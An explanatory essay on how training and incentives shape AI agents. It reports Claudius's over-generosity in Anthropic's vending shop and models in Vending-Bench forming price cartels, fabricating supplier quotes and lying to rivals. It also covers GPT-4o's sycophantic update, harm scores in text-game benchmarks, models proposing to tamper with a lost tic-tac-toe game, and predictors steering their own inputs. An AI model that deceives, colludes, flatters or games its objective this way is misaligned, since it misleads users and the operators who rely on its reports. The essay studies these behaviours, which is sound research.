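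On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It claimed to have gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. Claudius may have written as a human because it was conditioned on weeks of shop correspondence, and almost everyone who writes as a shop owner in the training text is human. The prompt did describe Claudius as a digital agent, but by then that line was a small part of the text.

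### A manager with the same habits

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also prompted it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Over this phase, weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

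Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop may not have become any less generous, because a full refund gives up the whole price and the staff discount gave up only a quarter of it.

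Some of the refunds may have been deserved, but bad pricing alone wouldn't obviously explain why refunds rose as discounts fell. It seems more likely that Claudius was generally inclined to give customers something, and that pressure against discounts led it to give refunds instead. Cash ran on the same underlying model, so it probably had the same inclination. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite its manager.

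It's hard to say what made the shop profitable, because Anthropic changed the models, prompts and tools during the same months and its employees were growing tired of asking for deals. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. That is plausible under either explanation of the losses, because a check supplies the missing cost and also puts a step between a customer's request and the model's answer.

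Claudius remained easy to fool. When it held a vote on the manager's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg." A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir." Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many such problems arose because training for helpfulness led the models to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice." Nobody has tested this by giving the same shop to a version of the model without that training.

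Wall Street Journal reporters exploited the same weakness when Anthropic let them test the system. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke buying things like a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

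The store in Slashdot's title is a later Andon Labs project. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the firm leased a shop for $7,500 a month and gave a Claude agent $100,000 and two human employees to run it. According to Slashdot's September headline, the store was losing money fast and had no customers. If that is accurate, excessive generosity to customers is very unlikely to have caused the losses.

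### The same business in a simulation

Andon Labs also tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or fell into a "meltdown" of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's context filled up.

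In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a prompt to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. Its score is the balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the second version added adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000. In a version where several models compete at one location, it organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Inc. quotes a message in which it told a supplier that other distributors were charging 50 to 80 cents for chips. Andon Labs says the model made up those prices.

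Claude Opus 5 averaged a balance of $11,182 in the vending test that July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints from customers who should have received refunds. In the office shop, Claudius and its manager had tripled refunds. Opus 5's balance was a record at the time, but it exceeded Opus 4.7's by only $245, and Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 on Opus 5's figure. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515.

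### Instruction, model and setting

The office shop and the simulation differ in too many ways to compare directly. Claudius ran on older models, was instructed to make profits, and dealt with real colleagues. Opus 4.6 was ordered to do whatever it took, and its suppliers and rivals were simulated.

The instruction probably matters, because a human manager who hears "whatever it takes" may conclude that the owner doesn't care about methods. But it can't explain the differences between models that took the same test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and that the firm found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour of the kind it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 also made less money. The next month, the firm's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing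 offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices.

Models therefore do not simply become more ruthless with each new release. They need some ability, since a model that forgets its own orders can't keep a cartel together, but what the developer rewards also seems to matter. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, made a similar point in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He thought everyday chatbots were less likely to lie to users because companies put models through final rounds of training to reinforce good behaviour.

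Scoring a model on profit in a simulation doesn't always make it a ruthless trader either. GPT-5.1 did poorly on Vending-Bench 2 because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier that had already gone out of business, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can. It resembled Claudius in this respect, despite having much harsher instructions.

The setting may still affect how a model treats lying. Nobody loses money when a simulated supplier believes a false quote, and a model that detects the simulation may treat the lie as a move in a game. Commentators on Andon Labs' results disagreed about whether this excuses the lying. Some pointed out that an honest person can be good at Diplomacy, a board game in which players deceive each other. Others replied that the test was fair, because a model that relies on its own ethics should follow them whatever the prompt says. The second view is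 safer for a company planning to use the model in a real business, since the model may not always distinguish a simulation from the real thing.

Andon Labs could easily run Opus 5 in the same simulation and change only the instruction, telling it to make a good profit honestly and lawfully. If the false quotes disappeared, most of the fault would lie in the prompt, and an employer could fix it by adding a sentence. If they continued, the model would be pursuing a higher balance despite its instructions. Such behaviour might come from the part of post-training that uses automatic rewards, where only the measured result counts. A habit of chasing scores would then have carried over from training, just as the habit of pleasing customers did, but none of these results tests that idea.

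### The GPT-4o update

Anthropic could only guess which part of training had made Claudius so generous, but OpenAI was able to say more about a similar fault in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

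A simple model shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Say the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a new signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal gets a weight of w and the main one gets the rest, the total rewards are

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest reply earns more as long as w is below one third. Suppose a developer adds two new signals of this kind, each with a weight of 0.2. With either one alone, the honest reply still earns more, 0.74 to 0.66. With both, w is 0.4 and the flattering reply earns more, 0.72 to 0.68. Testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the problem.

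OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and the standard evaluations, in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between replies, and how much they used the model. But training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a good result was likely whether or not the replies had improved.

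Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

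### Advice with no quick test

OpenAI listed as one of its main lessons that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice." It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. Because the thumbs-up signal also covered these conversations, OpenAI was rewarding the model's behaviour in a use it had paid little attention to.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. OpenAI did not say what share of them asked for personal advice, but if one in a hundred did, that would have been five million people a week.

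Flattery does more harm in personal advice than in most other uses. A programmer who gets praise for faulty code finds out when the program crashes. Someone who asks whether to break off contact with a sister may not learn that the answer was bad until years after giving it a thumbs-up. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure because users rarely come back to rate old advice.

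The conflict of interest also differs from the one in the shop, where Claudius pleased customers at the owner's expense. When ChatGPT flattered people who wanted advice, it pleased them at the time but could leave them worse off later. Telling the model to put the user first would help little, since it already did what users seemed to want.

### Truces in a battle royale

A more playful example comes from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes how eleven models played 30 games of battle royale, in which players fight until one is left. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed truces more often than any other model and kept giving its rivals its location. In one game it proposed teaming up four times in the first 50 turns and offered to help deal with a sniper, but no other model answered.

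Liang thinks training for cooperation held Sonnet back, and calls the loss an alignment tax. He contrasts Sonnet with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which ran its opponents over with cars and won 13 games. But Sonnet won five games, the second-highest number, when an equal share of the 29 games that had a winner would be between two and three. Sonnet also made 22 kills, compared with an average of about 18. GPT-5.4 made 38 kills but won only twice.

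Sonnet's requests for truces are well documented, but whether they hurt its results is not. Liang points to the seven games in which Sonnet killed nobody and the eight in which it died outside the shrinking safe zone, but three other models died there 13 times each, including GPT-5.4, the deadliest player. Another problem with the explanation from training is that Claude Haiku 4.5, also made by Anthropic, played in the same games, yet Liang describes Sonnet as the only model that kept trying to work with others. Blocking all messages in half of the games would test whether the truces hurt Sonnet's results. If they do, Sonnet should win more often when it can't propose them.

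### Whether these are just product faults

One could describe most of this without mentioning objectives or incentives. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to a good service outage report, except that the fault was a "personality bug." OpenAI found the bug, restored the old version and promised new tests. Anthropic improved its shop with a cost display and a checklist, much as it might have helped an inexperienced human shopkeeper.

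Many of the failures were simply errors, including the invented payment account and the missed sale of Irn-Bru. Knowing what training rewards doesn't help explain either one. A habit of agreeing is enough to explain the discounts, so there is no need to suppose that the models secretly wanted to be liked.

The GPT-4o update differs from an outage, though. During an outage, a system stops doing what its engineers built it to do, and their measurements usually show this. The updated GPT-4o did what its rewards favoured and passed a user trial that measured much the same thing, so anyone looking for a malfunction would have found none. But asking which replies earn a thumbs-up might have led someone to think of flattery before the release, and they could have written a test for it.

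The same question helps with jobs that nobody has tried yet. A company that puts an assistant in charge of approving expense claims can expect it to approve too many, because every claim is a polite request from a colleague. A spending limit might not be enough if the assistant, like Claudius, finds another way to grant the requests.

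## Text games with a score: the model as player

Players could get AI Dungeon to narrate almost anything. They can't do this in the text adventures of the 1980s, because an ordinary program keeps track of every room and object. These games also award points, so a language model playing one has an explicit aim, and researchers can observe how it treats the other characters while it tries to score.

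### Moral labels for old adventure games

The American company Infocom published many of the best-known text adventures, including Zork. After its source files resurfaced, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, turned 25 of the games into a test named after Pinocchio's conscience. A group of students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code, marking every place where the player could do something morally significant. The modified games report a label whenever the player does one of these things, so nobody has to judge the playthrough afterwards.

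Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder rates 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The students marked an action if at least one of five traditions (law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality and utilitarianism) treats it as significant. "Bad" means only that something about the action is bad, and a good enough reason could outweigh it. A player who steals a key to free a prisoner gets the same label as one who steals it for fun.

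The games often award points regardless of these distinctions or contrary to them. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives nothing for helping an old man. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels. An agent that learns only from points has an incentive to take such actions, although Infocom's writers did not design the scoring to train agents.

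Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with CALM, then the strongest agent of its kind. In CALM, a version of GPT-2 trained on walkthroughs proposes commands, and a second network learns from the points to choose among them by estimating each command's Q-value, the reward that will eventually follow. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, which scores how wrong each command is when phrased as a sentence beginning with "I". If the score passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value. A theft worth 6 would drop to −4, so the agent would walk north instead if that was worth 2.

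The table gives averages over the 25 games. Harm is the sum of the degrees of all bad actions towards others in a run, and progress is the share of the remaining points that the player earned.

| Player | Harm | Progress (%) | Harm per percent of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of GPT-2's commands | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CALM with artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
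| CALM with the true labels as conscience | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The artificial conscience reduced harm by 39 percent. (The paper's text gives 64 percent, but that is roughly how much higher CALM's harm was without the conscience.) The conscience probably would have done better if its input had included the scene as well as the command, since "I take the lantern" may or may not describe a theft. With the true labels, almost all the harm disappeared.

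Neither version slowed CALM's progress much, but CALM had little progress to lose, since it earned less than 4 percent of the available points. About one in six rewarded actions is immoral, so a player who refuses them all will eventually have to give up points and may get stuck. The experiment shows that a weak player can avoid needless harm without losing much progress, but a strong player might lose more.

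### Counting power and deception

Pan and colleagues published a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player picks actions from a list instead of typing them. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues described its labels and reran several of its agents in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025).

MACHIAVELLI measures three things. Ethical violations are rule-breaking actions of 13 types, including deception, manipulation, stealing, spying and killing. Disutility is the number of scenes in which the player's action leaves other characters worse off. Power is the player's ability to influence the world, scored by adding up four kinds of it over a playthrough: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. If a player lies to a guard and gets an appointment at court, the lie is a violation and the appointment adds to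 her power, but there is no disutility unless someone is left worse off. Power in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since an honest wage also adds to it.

The raw counts depend on what the games contain, so the benchmark divides them by the average for a player who chooses at random and multiplies by 100. Mujtaba and colleagues used ten games and trained a reward-seeking agent separately on each for 50,000 steps. The language model, a small open model called LLaMA 2 7B, chose actions without training on the games. One version of its prompt included a statement encouraging ethical behaviour.

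| Player | Points (% of maximum) | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-trained agent | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Reward-trained agent with conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
| Language model | 12.84 | 103.58 | 100.96 |
| Language model with moral prompt | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 |

The reward-trained agent earned more than twice as many points as the language model and committed over 50% more violations. The language model's points, violations and power were all close to those of the random player, so it may have committed fewer violations because it did not know how to win, rather than because it was more ethical. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4 in this role, and a model that plays competently is a better test of whether it holds back from violations.

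The moral prompt lowered the language model's violations by about 6 percent and its points by 3.5 percent. The drop in points was 0.45, about half of the model's 0.86-point lead over the random player. With ten playthroughs per game, differences this small could be luck. The effect also varied by type of violation. On the benchmark's scale, stealing fell from 90.9 to 80.3, deception stayed at about 107 or 108, and spying rose from 105.1 to 112.3.

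Restraint cost the reward-trained agent very different amounts depending on the method. The artificial conscience, which penalises bad actions during training, removed 35 percent of its violations for 7 percent of its points. Mujtaba and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no retraining. At each step, their program mixes the agent's probabilities for the available actions with those of a classifier that favours actions without a particular fault:

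P(action) = (1 − α) · P_agent(action) + α · P_classifier(action)

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 38 percent, but the agent scored 47 percent fewer points. These figures are averages over agents that each avoided only one fault. The classifier doesn't take winning into account, so giving it half the weight makes the agent a much weaker player. However, retraining takes hours for each game, while the mixture can be changed at any time, even to favour a fault that earlier training had suppressed.

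The researchers also found that agents that killed and physically harmed less tended to deceive and spy more. They attribute this to the games, which often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. If lies and killings count equally in the total number of violations, an agent that learned to lie its way past every guard might look no better than one that killed them.

### From Zork to TextQuests

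Around the same time, in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play Zork I, with a person copying text between the two programs. When asked about the game, ChatGPT described the goal as collecting treasures and solving puzzles. But when the researchers asked for its current goal at each of the first 70 steps of a walkthrough, it gave a good answer only 17 times. Usually it named the next action instead. After a climb down a cliff, it proposed climbing straight back up, perhaps because the description mentioned a climbable cliff.

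ChatGPT also failed to form a map. When asked where a single move would lead, it was right 75 percent of the time if the move had appeared in the walkthrough, and 29 percent of the time if the question reversed the move. This looks like inability, because imitating a good player would not involve getting lost.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) later tested much stronger models on the same 25 Infocom games. The prompt states the maximum score and that the goal is to finish the game. On each turn, the model writes a brief line of reasoning and one command, and the full record of the game stays in its context. It can't use outside tools, but it can return to any earlier point, as human players do with saved games. Each run lasts up to 500 steps. In half of the runs, the model also receives Infocom's official hint booklets, which contain graded and often cryptic clues.

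The table shows results for some of the 22 models. Progress is the share of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reached, and harm is the sum of degrees from Jiminy Cricket. Both are averaged over the games.

| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
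| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 10.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

GPT-5 finished five games with hints, but no model finished any without them. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones probably get further.

The hints supplied information the models lacked, so the improvement suggests inability rather than a different aim. The models also had memory problems in long games. With more than 100,000 tokens of history, they sometimes acted as if they had picked up an object when they hadn't, or walked in circles. In Wishbringer, most of them had trouble getting back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse their earlier moves. ChatGPT had the same trouble reversing paths two years earlier.

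### What the points and the harm scores measure

Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI both used the games' own points to measure success. Phan and colleagues replaced those scores with checkpoints because Infocom often gave points to encourage exploration or a second playthrough. One game, The Witness, has as many as 30 endings.

A player's score can diverge from their progress toward the ending. Consider a hypothetical game with ten optional treasures worth 5 points each and five puzzles on the way to the ending worth 10 points each. A player who finds eight treasures but solves no puzzles earns 40 points. Another who ignores the treasures and solves three puzzles earns only 30, but has reached 60 percent of the checkpoints. The first player is doing better if the assigned goal is points, but the second is more impressive to someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long plan.

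A sum of harmful actions has a different weakness, since it tends to grow as the game goes on. The expert walkthroughs in Jiminy Cricket had by far the highest total harm, 14.12, because the experts finished the games and the plots required some harm. The experts did less harm per percent of progress than any other player except the one that used the true labels. In TextQuests, every model made more progress with hints, and the harm scores of 15 of the 22 models also rose.

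Getting further in the game explains only part of the rise in harm. When Phan and colleagues extended the runs without hints from 500 to 800 steps, GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8 to 41.2 percent and its harm from 17.2 to 26.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose only from 23.2 to 25.4 percent, but its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Gemini's harm therefore grew by about 3 points per 100 steps in the first 500 steps and about 8 per 100 in the last 300. Perhaps a stuck player attacks whatever is in the room, or repeats a harmful action that didn't work. Returning to an earlier point could also inflate the total, because a model that tries the same theft three times from the same position has taken three harmful actions, though only one of them remains in the story.

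Dividing harm by the number of steps, as the researchers recommend for runs of different lengths, corrects for longer play but not for harm the plot requires. Dividing by progress instead can reverse the ranking. Without hints, Llama 4 Scout had the lowest total harm, 7.4, but its harm per percent of progress was 1.5, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Grok 4. However, this ratio understates needless cruelty by models that play well.

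A better measure would count only the harm that a player could have avoided while still finishing the game. The expert walkthroughs are a starting point, since they contain few unnecessary immoral actions. Their average harm score of 14.12 presumably includes runs that began partway through a game, as the other players' averages do, so finishing a full game would require more harm. If so, a good part of GPT-5's 21.8 with hints may have been unavoidable. Grok 4's harm is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 got further in both conditions and caused less harm. Each model played each game only once per condition, and the paper gives no margins of error.

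### A lost game of tic-tac-toe

A player who can't win may also tamper with the game, a form of specification gaming that chess agents have reportedly engaged in. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three reasoning models a lost tic-tac-toe position. The model plays X and has to move, but O threatens to complete both diagonals, and X can block only one.

The models read a description of the board, the software and the available actions, some of which amounted to tampering, and replied with what they would do. They did not play an actual game. Malmqvist varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the task. The table gives the percentage of replies that proposed tampering.

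| System prompt | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent whose aim is to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| An evil agent whose aim is to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| An agent that will do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| An agent that always finds a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
| An agent that never considers a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The "creative" prompt had the largest effect, with an average of about 75 percent across the models. (Malmqvist gives 77.3 percent, which doesn't quite match his table.) That prompt also tells the model that it wins even when the game looks hopeless, which comes close to asking for a trick when no legal move can save the position.

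Adding the word "evil" to the plain instruction to win, with almost no other change to the prompt, raised o3-mini's rate of tampering from 6 to 75 percent. Conditioning explains the increase, since an evil player is the sort of character who cheats. The goal and the position can't explain it because they were the same under both prompts.

When the prompt ruled out losing moves, the models proposed leaving the game in 51 to 66 percent of replies. Malmqvist suggests this is also a kind of specification gaming. The models could equally have been obeying the prompt, because every legal move led to a loss and leaving was the only honest way to follow the instruction.

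He also takes the results as a sign that better reasoning makes models more likely to cheat, since o3-mini averaged 37.1 percent, r1 27.5 and o1 17.5. Three models are too few to establish this, and o1 is a reasoning model too. The averages also depend on his choice of six prompts. With only the first two, all three models would have looked almost entirely honest. The study didn't compare the models with people. A single hypothetical reply also can't show in-context reward hacking, in which a model pushes harder towards a goal as it sees the results of its earlier actions.

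### The objection that it is only a game

People use results from text games to judge models in general. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center's public dashboard ranks leading models by risk, averaging their scores on tests that include MACHIAVELLI and TextQuests harm. Claude Opus 4.5, then newly released, ranked safest, with an average of 33.6. The newsletter describes TextQuests harm as a measure of how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions, but the score is a sum of degrees of harm.

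One objection is that these are only games. A person who follows an expert's walkthrough also takes many actions labeled harmful, and hurts nobody. The model is prompted to finish the game and earns points for some of the harmful actions. Refusing to kill a lizard that doesn't exist would just be bad play. On this view, a harmful move in a game is not evidence of how the model would handle a company's email.

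In agents like CALM, the network that learns to choose commands in one adventure is used only in that game, whereas a general language model uses the same parameters to play the game and answer email. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that agents trained on many games that don't penalize harm would carry over an indifference to it. Betley and colleagues found such spillover when they trained models on insecure code, but not when the requests in the training data openly asked for insecure code. Training on a game that openly calls for a villain may be just as harmless, but training on one that rewards cruelty without saying so may not be.

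None of the language models in TextQuests trained on their harm scores, so the question for them is whether they behave similarly outside the game. The tic-tac-toe study offers some evidence that a role can affect behavior beyond the game itself. The prompt told the model to be an evil player, and the model said it intended to tamper with the software. But it only stated this intention, and the situation was invented. A model might treat tampering there as another move in the game, just as a model in Vending-Bench might treat lying to a simulated supplier.

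Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined more directly how far a model's choices carry over from one setting to another. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, ranging from short delays to 100 deaths, to create 252 conflicts in which the model could keep its assigned goal only by causing the harm. They then presented these conflicts in different ways to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

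In the barest version, the model chooses between two labelled options. The researchers took the difference d between its scores for the two labels, which is the logarithm of the odds that it chooses harm. They also had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H. A simple rule then predicted the choices:

d ≈ a + b·G − c·H

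This rule explained 56 percent of the variation among combinations that were not used to fit it. The model accepted more harm when the goal was more important and refused more often when the harm was more serious. Under this rule, the objection is that a death in a game has a severity close to zero. That would be reasonable, and it would not make the model more likely to hurt a real person.

Jaipersaud and Creager next placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios. If fiction encouraged villainy, the model should have chosen harm more often. It chose harm less often:

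d_fiction ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 · d_bare

If the model chose harm 95 percent of the time in the bare version of a conflict (d = 3), it would do so only about 1 percent of the time in a story. The conflicts ranked from most to least risky in largely the same order in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. At least for this model, the bare version predicted fairly well which conflicts were riskiest, but it was a poor guide to how often the model would do harm.

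The form of the answer also affected how often the model chose harm. In the same scenarios, it did so 37.5 percent of the time when it picked a label, 47.8 percent when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8 percent when it had to call a software tool. A model that describes good behavior may therefore still act badly when it has tools. But in a separate test that asked for a choice and then an action, the model made the harmful tool call about 98 percent of the time after a harmful choice and about 3 percent after a refusal. The researchers sometimes inserted the choice themselves in that test, so the result shows how strongly the model follows what is already in the text.

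These results suggest that a model's choices in an invented setting carry some information about its choices in another, but that a harm rate from a game should not be applied directly to an office. However, the fictional scenarios were not games with points, and the researchers never observed the model in real use. Comparing many models' harm in TextQuests with their conduct in ordinary work would provide more direct evidence.

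The last experiment put the conflicts in a simulated mailbox. When the prompt spelled out the conflict and the harmful way to keep the goal, the model took the harmful action in 45.3 percent of runs. When it had to work out for itself which action would protect the goal, the rate was 25.4 percent. When it also had to find the relevant messages, the rate was only 2.8 percent. Jaipersaud and Creager separate two causes of such a low rate:

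share of runs with harm = share that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the hardest mailbox, 84 percent of runs never reached either the harmful action or a refusal. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm, or 2.8 percent of all runs. An evaluator who saw only that last figure might have called the model safe, although in most runs it had not got far enough to choose. Llama 4 Scout's low harm score in TextQuests may be misleading for the same reason, since the model made less than 5 percent progress.

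## Incentives that arise when predictions affect what happens next

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. If a newspaper announces that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a prediction that brings about its own truth. A prediction can also make itself false. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision, whose prediction is wrong whenever the drivers respond by braking in time.

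Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. A chatbot's replies affect what its user types next, and an agent's commands affect what it reads next. This influence alone does not give a text predictor an incentive to make the world easier to predict. Whether it gains one depends on how developers train it and how a program turns its probabilities into text.

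### A forced reply in chess

Suppose White has two plausible moves. After move A, Black has ten equally likely replies. Move B gives check and leaves Black only one legal reply. Human players choose A 60 percent of the time. A predictor that has learned this gives each reply to A a probability of 1/10, so its expected loss on the reply is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). After B, its loss on the reply is 0.

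Let q be the probability that the predictor gives to A. On records of finished games, its average loss over the two moves is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) + 0.6 × 2.30

The last term does not contain q, because the people who played these games had already chosen between A and B. Training can lower only the first two terms, whose sum is smallest at q = 0.6. The predictor therefore learns 60/40, and would do so even if A had a thousand replies.

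Now suppose the system plays White itself, choosing A with probability q, and a developer rewards it for low loss on the replies it provokes. Its average loss is

R(q) = 2.30 × q

which is smallest at q = 0, so the system always plays B. It does this even if B puts the queen on a square where Black's king has to take it. Such a system would predict its games very well and lose most of them.

### Byrnes's argument, step by step

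The developer in this example rewarded predictability directly. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, raised a less obvious possibility, that a system trained only to predict missing text might start to steer its own input. He labelled the essay brainstorming and had much more capable future systems in mind. His argument has four premises:

1. To predict the next word well, a system has to form expectations about the words after it.
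2. Someone puts the system in an interactive setting, where its outputs affect its later inputs.
3. The system picks up this connection, from experience or by reasoning.
4. When it chooses an output, it favours one that leads to more plausible text later.

If all four hold, the system chooses its outputs partly for their effects.

Predicting ordinary language can require looking ahead. For example, whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the word after the article. A commenter on Byrnes's essay tested GPT-3 on such cases and concluded that it probably does look ahead.

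Byrnes imagined asking a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then giving it journal articles about whichever material it named. Suppose that papers about pyrite tend to be confusing and papers about hematite tend to be clear. If the system compares each answer together with the articles that would follow it, it may find the hematite text more coherent and answer "hematite", whether or not hematite is the better material.

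A commenter called interstice found a mistake in this reasoning. If the answer "pyrite" always leads to an article about pyrite, the probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles add up to 100 percent, however strange each one is, so their strangeness is no evidence against the answer. In the chess example, the ten replies to A have a probability of 10 percent each, which add up to 100 percent, so A's probability stays at 60 percent. Byrnes accepted the point but still thought a system relying on rules of thumb could make the mistake, since people often reject a claim merely because it has an odd consequence.

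This mistake can occur even if the model does no reasoning. Suppose a program looks for the most likely sequence of two moves. Each sequence that starts with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent, while B with its forced reply has 40 percent. The program always picks B, although people prefer A. Byrnes described the same effect in a choice between 500 slightly different continuations and one certain one. As interstice pointed out, sampling continuations in proportion to their probabilities avoids this bias, so a developer can remove it without retraining the model.

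### The Predict-O-Matic and slow drift

Abram Demski's October 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about an imaginary machine that makes predictions for its owners. Such a machine could make self-fulfilling predictions even if no part of it searches for them.

Suppose people usually do what a model predicts. When it predicts outcome B, B always happens. When it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time and B happens the rest of the time. Its owners regularly retrain it so that it predicts each outcome as often as that outcome has occurred. If the model starts by predicting B half the time, B happens in 50.5 percent of cases, and the next version predicts B 50.5 percent of the time. Each retraining removes one percent of the remaining predictions of A. After 300 retrainings, the model predicts B about 98 percent of the time.

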